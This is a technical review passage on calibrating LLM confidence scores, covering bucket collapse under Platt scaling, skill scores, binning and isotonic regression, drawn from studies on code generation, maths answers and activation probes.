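Software engineering researchers have documented an extreme form of compression, in which Platt scaling gives nearly every answer the same probability. Some of their scores are based on the probabilities that the LLM gave to the tokens it wrote, and others on the LLM's own judgement of whether its code is correct, rather than on a probe. Platt scaling works the same way on these scores as on probe scores, because it needs only a score and a label for each answer.

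### Bucket collapse

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) first described the problem in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on three kinds of task. The LLMs wrote short Python functions from a description (164 problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 880 from MBPP), filled in a missing line in 1,988 functions from real projects, and repaired one-line bugs (two sets, of 120 and 3,000). They counted an answer as correct if it passed the available tests, except in the larger set of bugs, where it had to match the known repair exactly.

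The experiments compared several scores. Two were the average and the product of the token probabilities. The others were either the confidence the LLM stated as a number or the probability it gave to "True" when asked to answer "True" or "False" to whether its code was correct. The raw scores predicted correctness poorly. Among completed lines with an average token probability above 0.9, only 52% passed the tests.

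Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the logarithm of each score on four fifths of the answers, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every answer had a calibrated probability. The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03. But where a score had little relation to correctness, Platt scaling moved all its values to about the base rate, which they call **bucket collapse**. The ECE was then close to zero, as it is whenever every answer is given the base rate.

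To detect it, they used the **skill score**, which compares the Brier score B with that of a predictor that always states the base rate π:

skill score = (B_ref − B) / B_ref, where B_ref = π(1 − π)

A perfect predictor has a skill score of 1, always predicting the base rate scores 0, and anything worse is negative. In the Brier decomposition, the skill score is the difference between resolution and calibration error, divided by uncertainty. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the MBPP problems, so a Brier score of 0.20 on them is no better than always predicting 72%. Germany's weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

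Spiess and colleagues left out the ECE wherever the skill score was below 0.05, because a near-zero ECE would make a useless score look well calibrated. Excluding a baseline that used only code length, 18 of the 65 combinations of LLM, dataset and score had a skill score of at least 0.05. Scores with at least that much skill had an average ECE of 0.05 after calibration. This was worse than the overall average of 0.03, because the collapsed scores lowered the overall average.

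Was the fitted curve at fault, or were the scores just weak? Spiess and colleagues also report the AUROC of each raw score. With the equal-variance normal model, the AUROC and the base rate determine the skill score that perfect calibration would give, which can be compared with what Platt scaling achieved:

| LLM and task | Score | AUROC | Skill implied by AUROC | Skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
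| GPT-3.5, missing lines | average token probability | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, missing lines | "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP functions | average token probability | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP functions | "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Codex, 3,000 bugs | average token probability | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

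Platt scaling came close to the implied skill in every row, so it gave answers the base rate mostly because the scores were weak. Histogram binning could not have improved the results much. Spiess and colleagues didn't try it because they had only a few hundred examples for some tasks and expected more flexible methods to overfit. Even Platt scaling could need more than 64 labelled answers to do better than always predicting the base rate.

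With better scores, Platt scaling stopped giving every answer the base rate. When the task was to fill in missing lines of code, Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each marked correct or incorrect, before asking it to judge a new one. The skill score after Platt scaling stayed at 0 when the examples were chosen at random, but rose to 0.15 when they were similar to the new case.

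The definition of correctness mattered even more. The skill of GPT-3.5's multiplied token probabilities rose from 0.07 to 0.38 when a completed line had to match the original exactly instead of passing the tests. This makes sense because token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, which has more to do with reproducing the original line than with whether the code works.

### Applying a fitted curve to another task

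Spiess and colleagues also tested whether a curve fitted on one task works on another. For GPT-3.5's answers to the true-or-false question, swapping the curves of the two function-writing datasets lowered the skill score only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they fitted a curve to the product of the token probabilities for missing lines and applied it to whole functions, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

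The length of the code probably explains much of this failure. A function has many more tokens than a line, so the product of its token probabilities is much smaller. For GPT-3.5's functions, the raw products had an ECE of 0.63 on HumanEval and 0.71 on MBPP. These values almost equal the shares of correct answers (0.65 and 0.72), so nearly all the products were close to 0. Such a low score is a sign of an error in a single line, but most of the functions that received one were correct. Histogram binning fitted on single lines would have failed in the same way.

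### Averaged and minimum token probabilities

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied collapse on a larger scale, using 14 open LLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: repairing bugs, repairing security vulnerabilities, and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment ("code refinement"). Each task had 1,615 to 1,917 answers for calibration and 777 to 1,041 for testing.

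The experiments used three definitions of correctness. Exact match requires the revision to be identical to the reference solution, apart from spaces. Edit progress requires only that the revision be closer to the reference than the original code was. The third definition, used for vulnerabilities, requires the revision to pass a static analysis tool, which checks code without running it.

Most tokens in a code revision are easy to predict, so the few uncertain ones have little effect on the average token probability. Suppose a revision has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.20. The average is 0.982. If the uncertain token had a probability of 0.90 instead, the average would rise only to 0.989, while the minimum would rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

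Lin and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one set of scores must shift to match another, to measure how far apart the scores of correct and incorrect answers were. When the score was the arithmetic or geometric mean of the token probabilities, the distance was only 0.01 to 0.03 for most LLMs on bug repair and code refinement. When the score was the minimum token probability, the distance was 0.13 to 0.26 on bug repair judged by exact match.

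They then applied Platt scaling to the raw scores, using logistic regression with a penalty on the slope, and reported **bin coverage**, the number of ten equal-width probability bins that contain at least one calibrated answer. A coverage of 1 is bucket collapse. The table shows how many of the 14 LLMs collapsed with each score:

| Task and definition of correctness | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
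|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, exact match | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Bug repair, edit progress | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Vulnerability repair, edit progress | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Vulnerability repair, checks passed | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Code refinement, exact match | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Code refinement, edit progress | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When the averaged scores didn't collapse, they usually covered only two or three bins. On bug repair, the minimum covered five to nine bins. For Llama-3.1-8B judged by exact match, the Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.21 with the arithmetic mean and 0.16 with the minimum. The LLM got 33% of these answers right, so the skill scores were about 0.05 with the mean and 0.28 with the minimum.

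Bin coverage should be read together with the skill score, because coverage depends partly on where the bin edges fall. Outputs between 0.39 and 0.41 cover two bins, while the wider range from 0.41 to 0.49 covers only one. Noise can also raise coverage without adding information.

### Weak scores or a penalised slope

Lin and colleagues point out that the averaged scores of correct and incorrect answers lie so close together that Platt scaling needs a steep slope to separate them, and that a standard penalty works against such a slope. The earlier example with scores of 0.60 and 0.66 shows this effect. But closely spaced scores don't prove that the penalty caused Platt scaling to give every answer the base rate, because scores that predict correctness poorly can produce the same result.

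The rankings help to tell the two causes apart. Lin and colleagues report Kendall's τ_b, a measure of rank agreement. If few scores are tied, its relation to AUROC is approximately

τ_b = (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(2π(1 − π))

On vulnerability repair judged by passed checks, τ_b for the averaged scores was between 0.03 and 0.12, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.60. With scores this weak, giving every answer the base rate is close to correct, and binning would improve on that only slightly.

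In code refinement, by contrast, τ_b with exact match was at least 0.32 for every LLM, which implies an AUROC of at least about 0.73. The averaged scores ranked answers slightly better than the minimum did. Lin and colleagues suggest that reviewers' comments often allow several good revisions, so a low-probability token may mean that the LLM had several correct options. Even so, Platt scaling of the arithmetic mean gave every answer roughly the base rate for nine of the 14 LLMs.

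The penalty is large enough to explain this. Suppose the 1,917 calibration answers have a base rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.73, and the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 0.02. Under the equal-variance model, the correct slope is 38, and the middle 80% of the probabilities should run from 0.06 to 0.39. With the common default penalty, the slope is only about 5, and they run from 0.18 to 0.23. If the means differed by 0.20, the correct slope would be 3.8, and the penalty would lower it by only about 6%.

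Lin and colleagues didn't refit the curve without the penalty, so this explanation remains untested. The wrong shape could also have contributed. Removing the penalty can let the slope grow without limit when a score separates correct and incorrect answers almost perfectly. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a basic fitting routine reached a slope of almost 80,000 for one such group. Standardising the scores and keeping a mild penalty avoids both problems.

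For code refinement, the calibration and test answers also came from different datasets, a problem that no slope could fix. CodeLlama-70B matched the reference in 52% of the test cases, but Platt scaling turned its averaged scores into probabilities with a mean of only about 0.21, giving an ECE of 0.31. The probabilities had moved towards the base rate of the calibration set, which was much lower than 52%. Bucket collapse therefore gives a low ECE only if the calibration and test sets have the same base rate.

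Averaging token probabilities doesn't always make Platt scaling collapse to the base rate. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, applied Platt scaling to the geometric mean of token probabilities for short summaries of code. They used 5,000 examples for each of two programming languages, and counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to one written by a human. Three LLMs had skill scores between 0.03 and 0.11. As with exact matches in Spiess and colleagues' experiments, correctness here meant resembling human text, which token probabilities are better suited to predict.

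### Local Platt scaling

Lin and colleagues also developed local Platt scaling, which fits a separate curve to each group of similar answers. Chen and colleagues similarly fitted a separate isotonic regression to each group of questions. Lin and colleagues find the groups by using a separate embedding model to turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, reducing the list to 20 dimensions, adding the raw score, and running a clustering algorithm. They calibrate a new answer with the curve of its nearest group. If the answer fits no group, they either use the global curve or keep the raw score.

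The method helped most on code refinement, where it lowered the ECE of the minimum token probability by up to 0.16. In most of those cases, answers outside every group kept their raw scores, so part of the gain may come from relying less on an unsuitable calibration set. The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lin and colleagues report results for the clustering settings that worked best. They found that choosing good settings for code refinement required labels for 20% to 40% of the test answers.

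On vulnerability repair judged by passed checks, local Platt scaling ended every collapse among the scores that Lin and colleagues tried it on. They did not try it on the averages. Spreading predictions over more bins didn't always make them more accurate than the base rate, however. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average of the least probable tokens went from one bin to three, but its Brier score was 0.20, about the same as for always stating the base rate of 73%.

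### Whether binning was tested where it could help

Lin and colleagues also tried histogram binning and isotonic regression in place of Platt scaling. On bug and vulnerability repair, each changed the ECE by at most 0.03 and the Brier score by about 0.01. Histogram binning sometimes covered fewer bins than Platt scaling, for example five instead of eight for CodeLlama-70B on bug repair. Temperature scaling, which has no intercept, was often much worse, with an ECE up to 0.19 higher.

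Lin and colleagues compared binning with Platt scaling only on the minimum token probability, and only for the two best LLMs on each task. These scores were already well spread, and Platt scaling hadn't collapsed on any of them. The result suggests that the choice of mapping matters little for such scores, but it doesn't show how binning would perform for the averaged scores on which Platt scaling did collapse.

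Platt scaling came closest to giving every answer the base rate for Llama-3.1-70B on vulnerability repair, with correctness judged by passed checks. The minimum score covered only three bins after Platt scaling and two after histogram binning, and both methods had the same ECE and Brier score, as expected for a weak score.

The averaged scores on code refinement would be a better test, because they ranked answers well and Platt scaling still gave every answer the base rate. Equal-mass bins should spread the probabilities out again, but equal-width bins might not. Lin and colleagues describe histogram binning as using bins fixed in advance, so their version might also have given every answer the base rate. The test should also include Platt scaling on standardised scores, which could recover the same information as equal-mass bins with only two parameters.

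In a later study, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four open LLMs write programs, then averaged the token probabilities over either the whole program or its least probable tenth. They calibrated both averages with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression, a flexible mapping that has no slope for a penalty to flatten. The highest skill score was still only 0.041. They also tested 17 scores computed from the generated code, and the best for each LLM and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. For programs judged by tests, as in the work of Spiess and colleagues, the main problem seems to be that the scores are weak.

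An LLM's activations may contain more information about correctness than its token probabilities do. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) predicted which lines of a generated program would need to change. To get labels, they had stronger LLMs make the smallest repair that passed the tests, and marked the lines it changed. Platt scaling on token probabilities gave every line roughly the base rate, but probes on the activations of a small LLM reached a skill score of about 0.2, even for code written by much larger LLMs.

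## Comparisons of calibration methods, from early classifiers to LLM probes

Researchers compared these calibration methods on ordinary classifiers long before LLM probes existed. No method was best in every case, because different classifiers distort their scores in different ways.

### Early classifiers and image networks

Histogram binning was first used to correct the scores of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats its inputs as independent. When the inputs overlap, naive Bayes counts the same evidence several times, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan tested the method on data from a charity's mailed appeals for donations. Deciding whom to write to requires calibrated probabilities because each letter costs money. Sorting the scores into equal-mass bins considerably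 improved the probabilities from naive Bayes. For decision trees, they recommended other corrections.

Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). Platt scaling suited classifiers whose scores avoid 0 and 1, such as support vector machines and random forests, because the fraction of positive cases rises with the score in an S-shaped curve. A random forest's scores avoid the extremes because it averages its trees' predictions, and a few trees usually disagree even about a clear case. Isotonic regression could correct any distortion that kept the scores in the right order, but it tended to overfit with fewer than about 1,000 calibration examples. With more, it did at least as well as Platt scaling.

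*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) compared binning with temperature scaling on image classifiers. Temperature scaling usually had the lower ECE, although it fits only one parameter.

That result is weak evidence about probes. The image networks were mostly overconfident, which a single temperature can correct, whereas class weights can shift all of a probe's scores to one side. Binning was also harder on images because it needed a separate set of bins for every class, while a probe needs only one mapping. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 25,000 calibration images include only about 25 examples of each. Temperature scaling can lower the top probability among 1,000 classes to about 0.001, but it can't move a probe's score from above 0.5 to below it, because a probe has only two outcomes.

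### Platt scaling and isotonic regression on medical probes

The rule of thumb from 2005 favours Platt scaling on the small calibration sets that are common in probe research. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues seem to confirm it. On 100 calibration statements, Platt scaling left a lower mean ECE than isotonic regression, but the gap varied widely with the writing style. These are averages over the four LLMs:

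| Writing style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

The mappings nearly tied on the textbook style, which was also the style of the probes' training data. Isotonic regression had no more labels for that style than for the others, so a small sample can't fully explain its poor results on the others. Mishra and colleagues describe fitting both mappings on textbook statements, but it is unclear whether they refitted them for each style. If they didn't, the table mostly shows how well each mapping transfers to a new style. Isotonic regression would have assigned extreme probabilities to scores that were extreme only because of the writing style, while Platt scaling's flatter curve would have reduced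 this error.

The ECE doesn't show which mapping gave more useful probabilities, since a constant 50% would have scored zero here.

Platt scaling also compressed the scores, as one question about p-values shows. The probe for Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer a raw score of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, still in the wrong order. Because the two raw scores are almost at the ends of the scale, a rising curve fitted to raw scores can give hardly any answer a probability below 0.249 or above 0.795. On textbook statements, the same LLM's probe had an AUROC of about 0.80. At that AUROC and a base rate of 50%, the equal-variance normal model puts the middle 80% of calibrated probabilities between 0.14 and 0.86. The curve therefore compressed the scores somewhat more than their ranking justified. Fitting it to log-odds might have helped, because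 log-odds clearly separate a score of 0.99 from one of 0.9999.

### Lower ECE with a worse Brier score

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report Brier scores as well as ECE. They wanted to combine human and AI judgements on safety-related tasks, such as spotting deceptive messages or refusing dangerous household instructions, by using whichever judgement came with more confidence. One of their measures of the AI's confidence was a probe on the middle layer's activations at the answer's last token. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network.

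| Probe | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt scaling | Brier score, raw | Brier score, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural network | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

Before and after calibration, the neural network had the lower ECE and the linear probe had the lower Brier score. After Platt scaling, the linear probe's probabilities matched observed accuracy less closely than the neural network's but separated correct from incorrect answers better. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked the less informative probe.

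In two datasets, every probability from the calibrated neural network was lower than the human raters' confidence, so the system acting on these probabilities always used the human answer. When all outputs fall on the same side of a threshold, the differences between them do not affect the decision.

However, always choosing the human can be right. On a set of factual questions that people could look up, the LLM answered 8% correctly and the human raters 80%. The linear probe had calibrated scores for seven datasets, and it produced better decisions than both the LLM alone and the humans alone on only two of them, by at most about two percentage points.

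### Probes without a separate mapping

A probe trained on enough suitable labels may not need a separate calibration mapping. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an LLM's expected accuracy on a question before it answered. Each label was the share of correct responses in 100 attempts, a much less noisy estimate of that accuracy than one attempt scored 0 or 1.

They compared the probe with the LLM's stated chance of answering correctly and with the probability the LLM gave to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer the question. They calibrated both scores with isotonic regression on the training questions but used the probe's output as it was.

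Three LLMs and seven datasets gave 21 comparisons. The probe had the lowest Brier score in 12, a score calibrated with isotonic regression in eight, and the LLM's uncorrected stated confidence in one. The results depended heavily on the LLM. The probe was best on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B but on none for gpt-oss-20b, whose stated confidence worked unusually well.

The amount of training data probably mattered too. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had only 348 training questions, and isotonic regression on one of the other scores beat the probe there for two of the three LLMs. A probe has to fit thousands of weights, so it probably needs more data than isotonic regression, which takes a single number as input.

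Isotonic regression improved the Brier score in 41 of 42 cases, sometimes by a lot. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it lowered the Brier score of the "Yes" probability from 0.601 to 0.028. But the LLM answered only 3% of these questions correctly, so always stating 3% would have scored no worse than 0.030. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning the base rate. The probe scored 0.031, which is no better than always stating 3%.

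Base rates also complicate comparisons between LLMs. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a probe predicts how often a reasoning model will solve a maths problem, using the model's activations before and after it writes a question about its own partial solution. The probe's Brier score was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, but the larger model also solves more problems. Without extended reasoning, a majority vote over its answers to competition problems was right 88.5% of the time, against 76.5% for the smaller model. Always predicting those rates would give Brier scores of 0.10 for the larger model and 0.18 for the smaller. The difference in the probe's scores may therefore not reflect better calibration, although Luo and colleagues describe it as calibration improving with model size.

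### Confidence scores for maths answers

Studies of other LLM scores use larger calibration sets than most probe studies. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open LLMs on three sets of maths word problems, with 7,473 calibration questions for GSM8K, 919 for the harder GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP.

The simplest score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. It was far too high, with an average ECE of 0.26 over the 15 combinations of LLM and dataset. Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE to 0.07. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.04 and did better than temperature scaling in all 15 cases.

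They also asked each LLM to judge whether its own answer was true, and scored the answer by dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For this score they used Platt scaling instead of temperature scaling. The average ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.04 with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Platt scaling did better in eight cases and isotonic regression in six, with one tie. Isotonic regression therefore had a clear advantage only over temperature scaling, which has a single parameter. This is consistent with the idea that adding an intercept closes the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the two comparisons used different scores.

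Temperature scaling did better here than the two-outcome formula allows. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSMHard, the average score was 0.98, but only 26% of the answers were correct. If a temperature could lower those scores only to 0.5, the ECE could not have fallen much below 0.24, yet it fell to 0.105. Ma and colleagues evidently divided the logits, the scores that the LLM gives to every possible token, by the temperature. This can push the chosen token's probability well below 0.5. When only the final score is available, as with most probes, temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

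#### A nearly flat curve with an excellent ECE

Some of the fitted Platt curves were almost flat. For a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the curve for SVAMP had a slope of 0.022 and an intercept of 0.83. This curve, applied to the log-odds of the scores, turns 0.5 into 0.70, 0.99 into 0.72 and 0.9999 into 0.74. The LLM answered 73% of the test questions correctly, so nearly every answer received a probability close to the base rate. The ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.013, one of the best results for any score in the study.

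Spiess and colleagues found the same collapse in generated code. The ECE alone doesn't show whether the score or the curve caused it.

Another curve, for Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, sloped the wrong way. Its slope was −0.30, so higher scores got lower probabilities. The model answered 94% of the test questions correctly. At that accuracy, it would have made only about 40 errors on the 700 calibration questions, so noise could easily have reversed a weak relation between score and correctness. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the scores and would have returned a flat line. Both methods had an ECE of 0.032.

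#### Scores that all fall into one bin

The two Qwen models also show how equal-width binning can fail. Ma and colleagues used ten bins and reported both the ECE, which is the average gap, and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For the answer probabilities of both Qwen models, the two measures agreed to within 0.001 on every dataset, probably because nearly all the scores lay between 0.9 and 1 and fell into a single bin.

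Histogram binning with the same ten bins would therefore have given every answer the same probability, the base rate. Equal-mass bins or isotonic regression could still separate a score of 0.999 from one of 0.99999, but this would be useful only to the extent that such small differences predict correctness.

#### How much 50 labels achieve

Ma and colleagues found that 50 calibration questions were enough to improve calibration substantially, especially on GSMHard. They explain that a random sample of hard questions contains more errors, so fewer questions are needed to detect the overconfidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 50 questions contain about 32 wrong answers on GSMHard but only nine on GSM8K.

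Another, simpler explanation is that giving every answer the same probability can produce a low ECE. If that probability is the share of correct answers in a sample of 50 labelled ones, sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04 on GSM8K and 0.06 on GSMHard. Isotonic regression fitted to all the calibration questions, which number in the thousands, had ECEs of 0.056 and 0.064, so it does no better by this measure. GSMHard also had more room for improvement, because its raw ECE was 0.62, compared with 0.17 for GSM8K.

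So 50 labels are enough to correct the average, but they may not be enough to learn how accuracy changes with the score. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration samples that contain more errors. That could help fit the shape of the curve, but it lowers the share of correct answers in the sample, so the user would have to weight the answers or shift the intercept back afterwards.

More labels don't help if they come from a different source than the test questions. On GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's self-assessment from 0.055 to 0.076. Overfitting is an unlikely cause with 7,473 calibration questions, but those questions came from the public training set, and LLMs may have been trained on similar or identical ones. If the LLM was more accurate on them than on the test set, any mapping fitted to them would give probabilities that were too high on the test set.

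### Binning of class probabilities

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared temperature scaling with scaling-binning, a form of binning, using ten equal-mass bins. They had LLaMA-2-7B classify texts by in-context learning, which means putting a few solved examples into the prompt instead of retraining the LLM. The score was the probability the LLM gave to its chosen label.

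The table shows the ECE with four examples in the prompt, when they fitted each mapping on prompts with the same number of examples.

| Task | Raw | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| AGNews, topics of news articles | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.101 |
| CB, whether a text supports a claim | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.101 |

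With a single example in the prompt, the contrast on film reviews was even greater: 0.197 for temperature scaling and 0.007 for scaling-binning.

Scaling-binning's large improvement probably comes from a better fitted curve, not from the bins. Averaging the curve's outputs within each bin usually changes ECE little, because ECE is itself computed over bins. A curve with an intercept, for instance, could correct an LLM's bias toward one label, which temperature scaling can't do. A fair test would compare each curve with and without bins.

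To show that binning preserved the useful differences between answers, Zhang and colleagues would need a Brier score or log loss as well.

### Using a fitted mapping elsewhere

Every mapping is fitted to the base rate and score distribution of its calibration set, and either can change when the mapping is used elsewhere. Ma and colleagues fitted mappings to the answer probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and applied them unchanged to another dataset or to the other LLM. The table combines their raw ECE values with the changes they report.

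| Mapping fitted on | Applied to | Raw ECE | With isotonic regression | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
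| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Mappings fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, while mappings fitted on GSMHard usually worsened it on GSM8K. Base rates explain most of this difference, because Llama answered 82% of the GSM8K questions correctly but only 35% of the GSMHard questions. A mapping fitted on GSM8K lowers the probe's scores, but they remain much too high for GSMHard. A mapping fitted on GSMHard lowers them so far that they become too low for GSM8K.

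If only the base rate has changed, one can roughly correct the probabilities by estimating the new base rate from a small labelled sample and rescaling the odds to match. Qwen's accuracy rises from 70% on GSMHard to 94% on GSM8K, so this correction changes a probability of 0.70 to 0.94.

No such correction works when the mapping comes from another LLM whose scores have a different distribution. Qwen's answer probabilities were almost all very close to 1, so a score of 0.95 was unusually low for Qwen but ordinary for Llama. Isotonic regression fitted to Qwen's scores therefore gave many of Llama's correct answers very low probabilities.

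Temperature scaling did even worse. The best temperature on GSM8K was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. When applied to Llama, Qwen's temperature spread the probabilities so thinly over the vocabulary that those of the chosen tokens fell almost to zero. The resulting ECE of 0.82 equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if nearly every output were close to zero. Temperature scaling probably appears to help in the last row of the table only because the LLM there fails on two thirds of the questions, so outputs near zero are closer to its accuracy.

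Even a change of prompt can worsen calibration. When Zhang and colleagues fitted scaling-binning on prompts without examples and applied it to prompts with four, the ECE on film reviews was 0.062, compared with 0.004 for a mapping fitted on four-example prompts. On news topics, the same transfer raised the ECE only from 0.005 to 0.013.

Changing how randomly an LLM samples its answers worsened the probe's predictions less. Yang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of Olmo-3-7B from 0.6 to 0.15, and the probe's Brier score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 0.110 to 0.132. The ranking of the confidence measures stayed mostly the same across the LLMs and datasets they tested.

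### Separate mappings for different groups

A mapping can also be miscalibrated for particular kinds of question in its own calibration data, if those data combine several kinds. Suppose two datasets contain the same number of answers with a raw score of 0.7, and 80% of these answers are correct in one dataset but only 40% in the other. A mapping fitted to both datasets gives all these answers a probability of 0.6. Their ECE is then zero when the datasets are combined, but 0.2 within each dataset.

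Shi and colleagues measured this effect on scores such as stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. Mappings fitted on all their training data had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.09 on the combined test data but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. They conclude that the combined ECE mostly measures how well the mapping fits the mixture of datasets, while a user with one kind of task encounters the within-dataset error.

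Noise may explain part of the difference, because smaller test sets inflate ECE. The smallest dataset had 58 test questions. With those questions spread over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities near 0.5 would have an expected ECE of about 0.17.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* proposes group-wise binning, which fits separate bins for each kind of question. Groups may overlap, since a question can be both medical and multiple-choice. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues aim for calibrated probabilities in many overlapping groups at once. They form the groups by clustering similar prompts and answers, or by asking the LLM yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

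Binning each group separately requires many labels. With eight groups, ten bins per group, 1,000 labels and accuracies near 50%, the typical error of each bin's estimated accuracy is about 0.14, nearly as large as the errors that Shi and colleagues measured within datasets. A group without labelled answers gets no mapping. Shi and colleagues' linear probe had no calibrated scores for a large set of cultural-knowledge questions because the training data contained no questions of that type.

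Platt scaling with one slope for all groups and a separate intercept for each needs fewer parameters. Eight groups need nine, and the typical error from noise falls to about 0.05. This works if the groups differ mainly in their base rates. If the score predicts correctness well in one group and poorly in another, the groups need different slopes too.

### Which comparisons included binning

For each comparison, the table lists the score, the calibration data and the result. The entry for Lin and colleagues refers to their tests on generated code. Unless otherwise noted, the winner is the mapping with the lowest ECE.

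| Study | Score | Calibration examples | Methods | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana | ordinary classifiers | various sizes | Platt, isotonic | Platt below about 1,000 examples, isotonic or a tie above |
| Guo and colleagues | image classifiers | thousands | temperature, binning, isotonic, others | usually temperature |
| Zhang and colleagues | probability of a class label | training split | temperature, scaling-binning | scaling-binning |
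| Lin and colleagues | minimum token probability | 1,615 to 1,917 | Platt, temperature, binning, isotonic | no clear winner, temperature often worst |
| Ma and colleagues | answer-token probability | 700 to 7,473 | temperature, isotonic | isotonic in 15 of 15 cases |
| Ma and colleagues | self-assessment | 700 to 7,473 | Platt, isotonic | Platt in 8 cases, isotonic in 6, one tie |
| Yang and colleagues | stated confidence and probability of "Yes" | 348 to 12,000 | none, isotonic | isotonic in 41 of 42 cases, by Brier score |
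| Mishra and colleagues | linear probe | 100 | none, Platt, isotonic | Platt |
| Shi and colleagues | linear and neural probes | training split | none, Platt | Platt |

Only three of these studies fitted bins of any kind, and none of the three used a probe. Lin and colleagues compared histogram binning with Platt scaling on LLM scores, but those scores were already well spread. Liu and colleagues did bin the scores of a probe, but the table includes no comparison of histogram binning with Platt scaling on bunched probe scores that uses the same labels for both methods and reports a Brier score or log loss on new answers.
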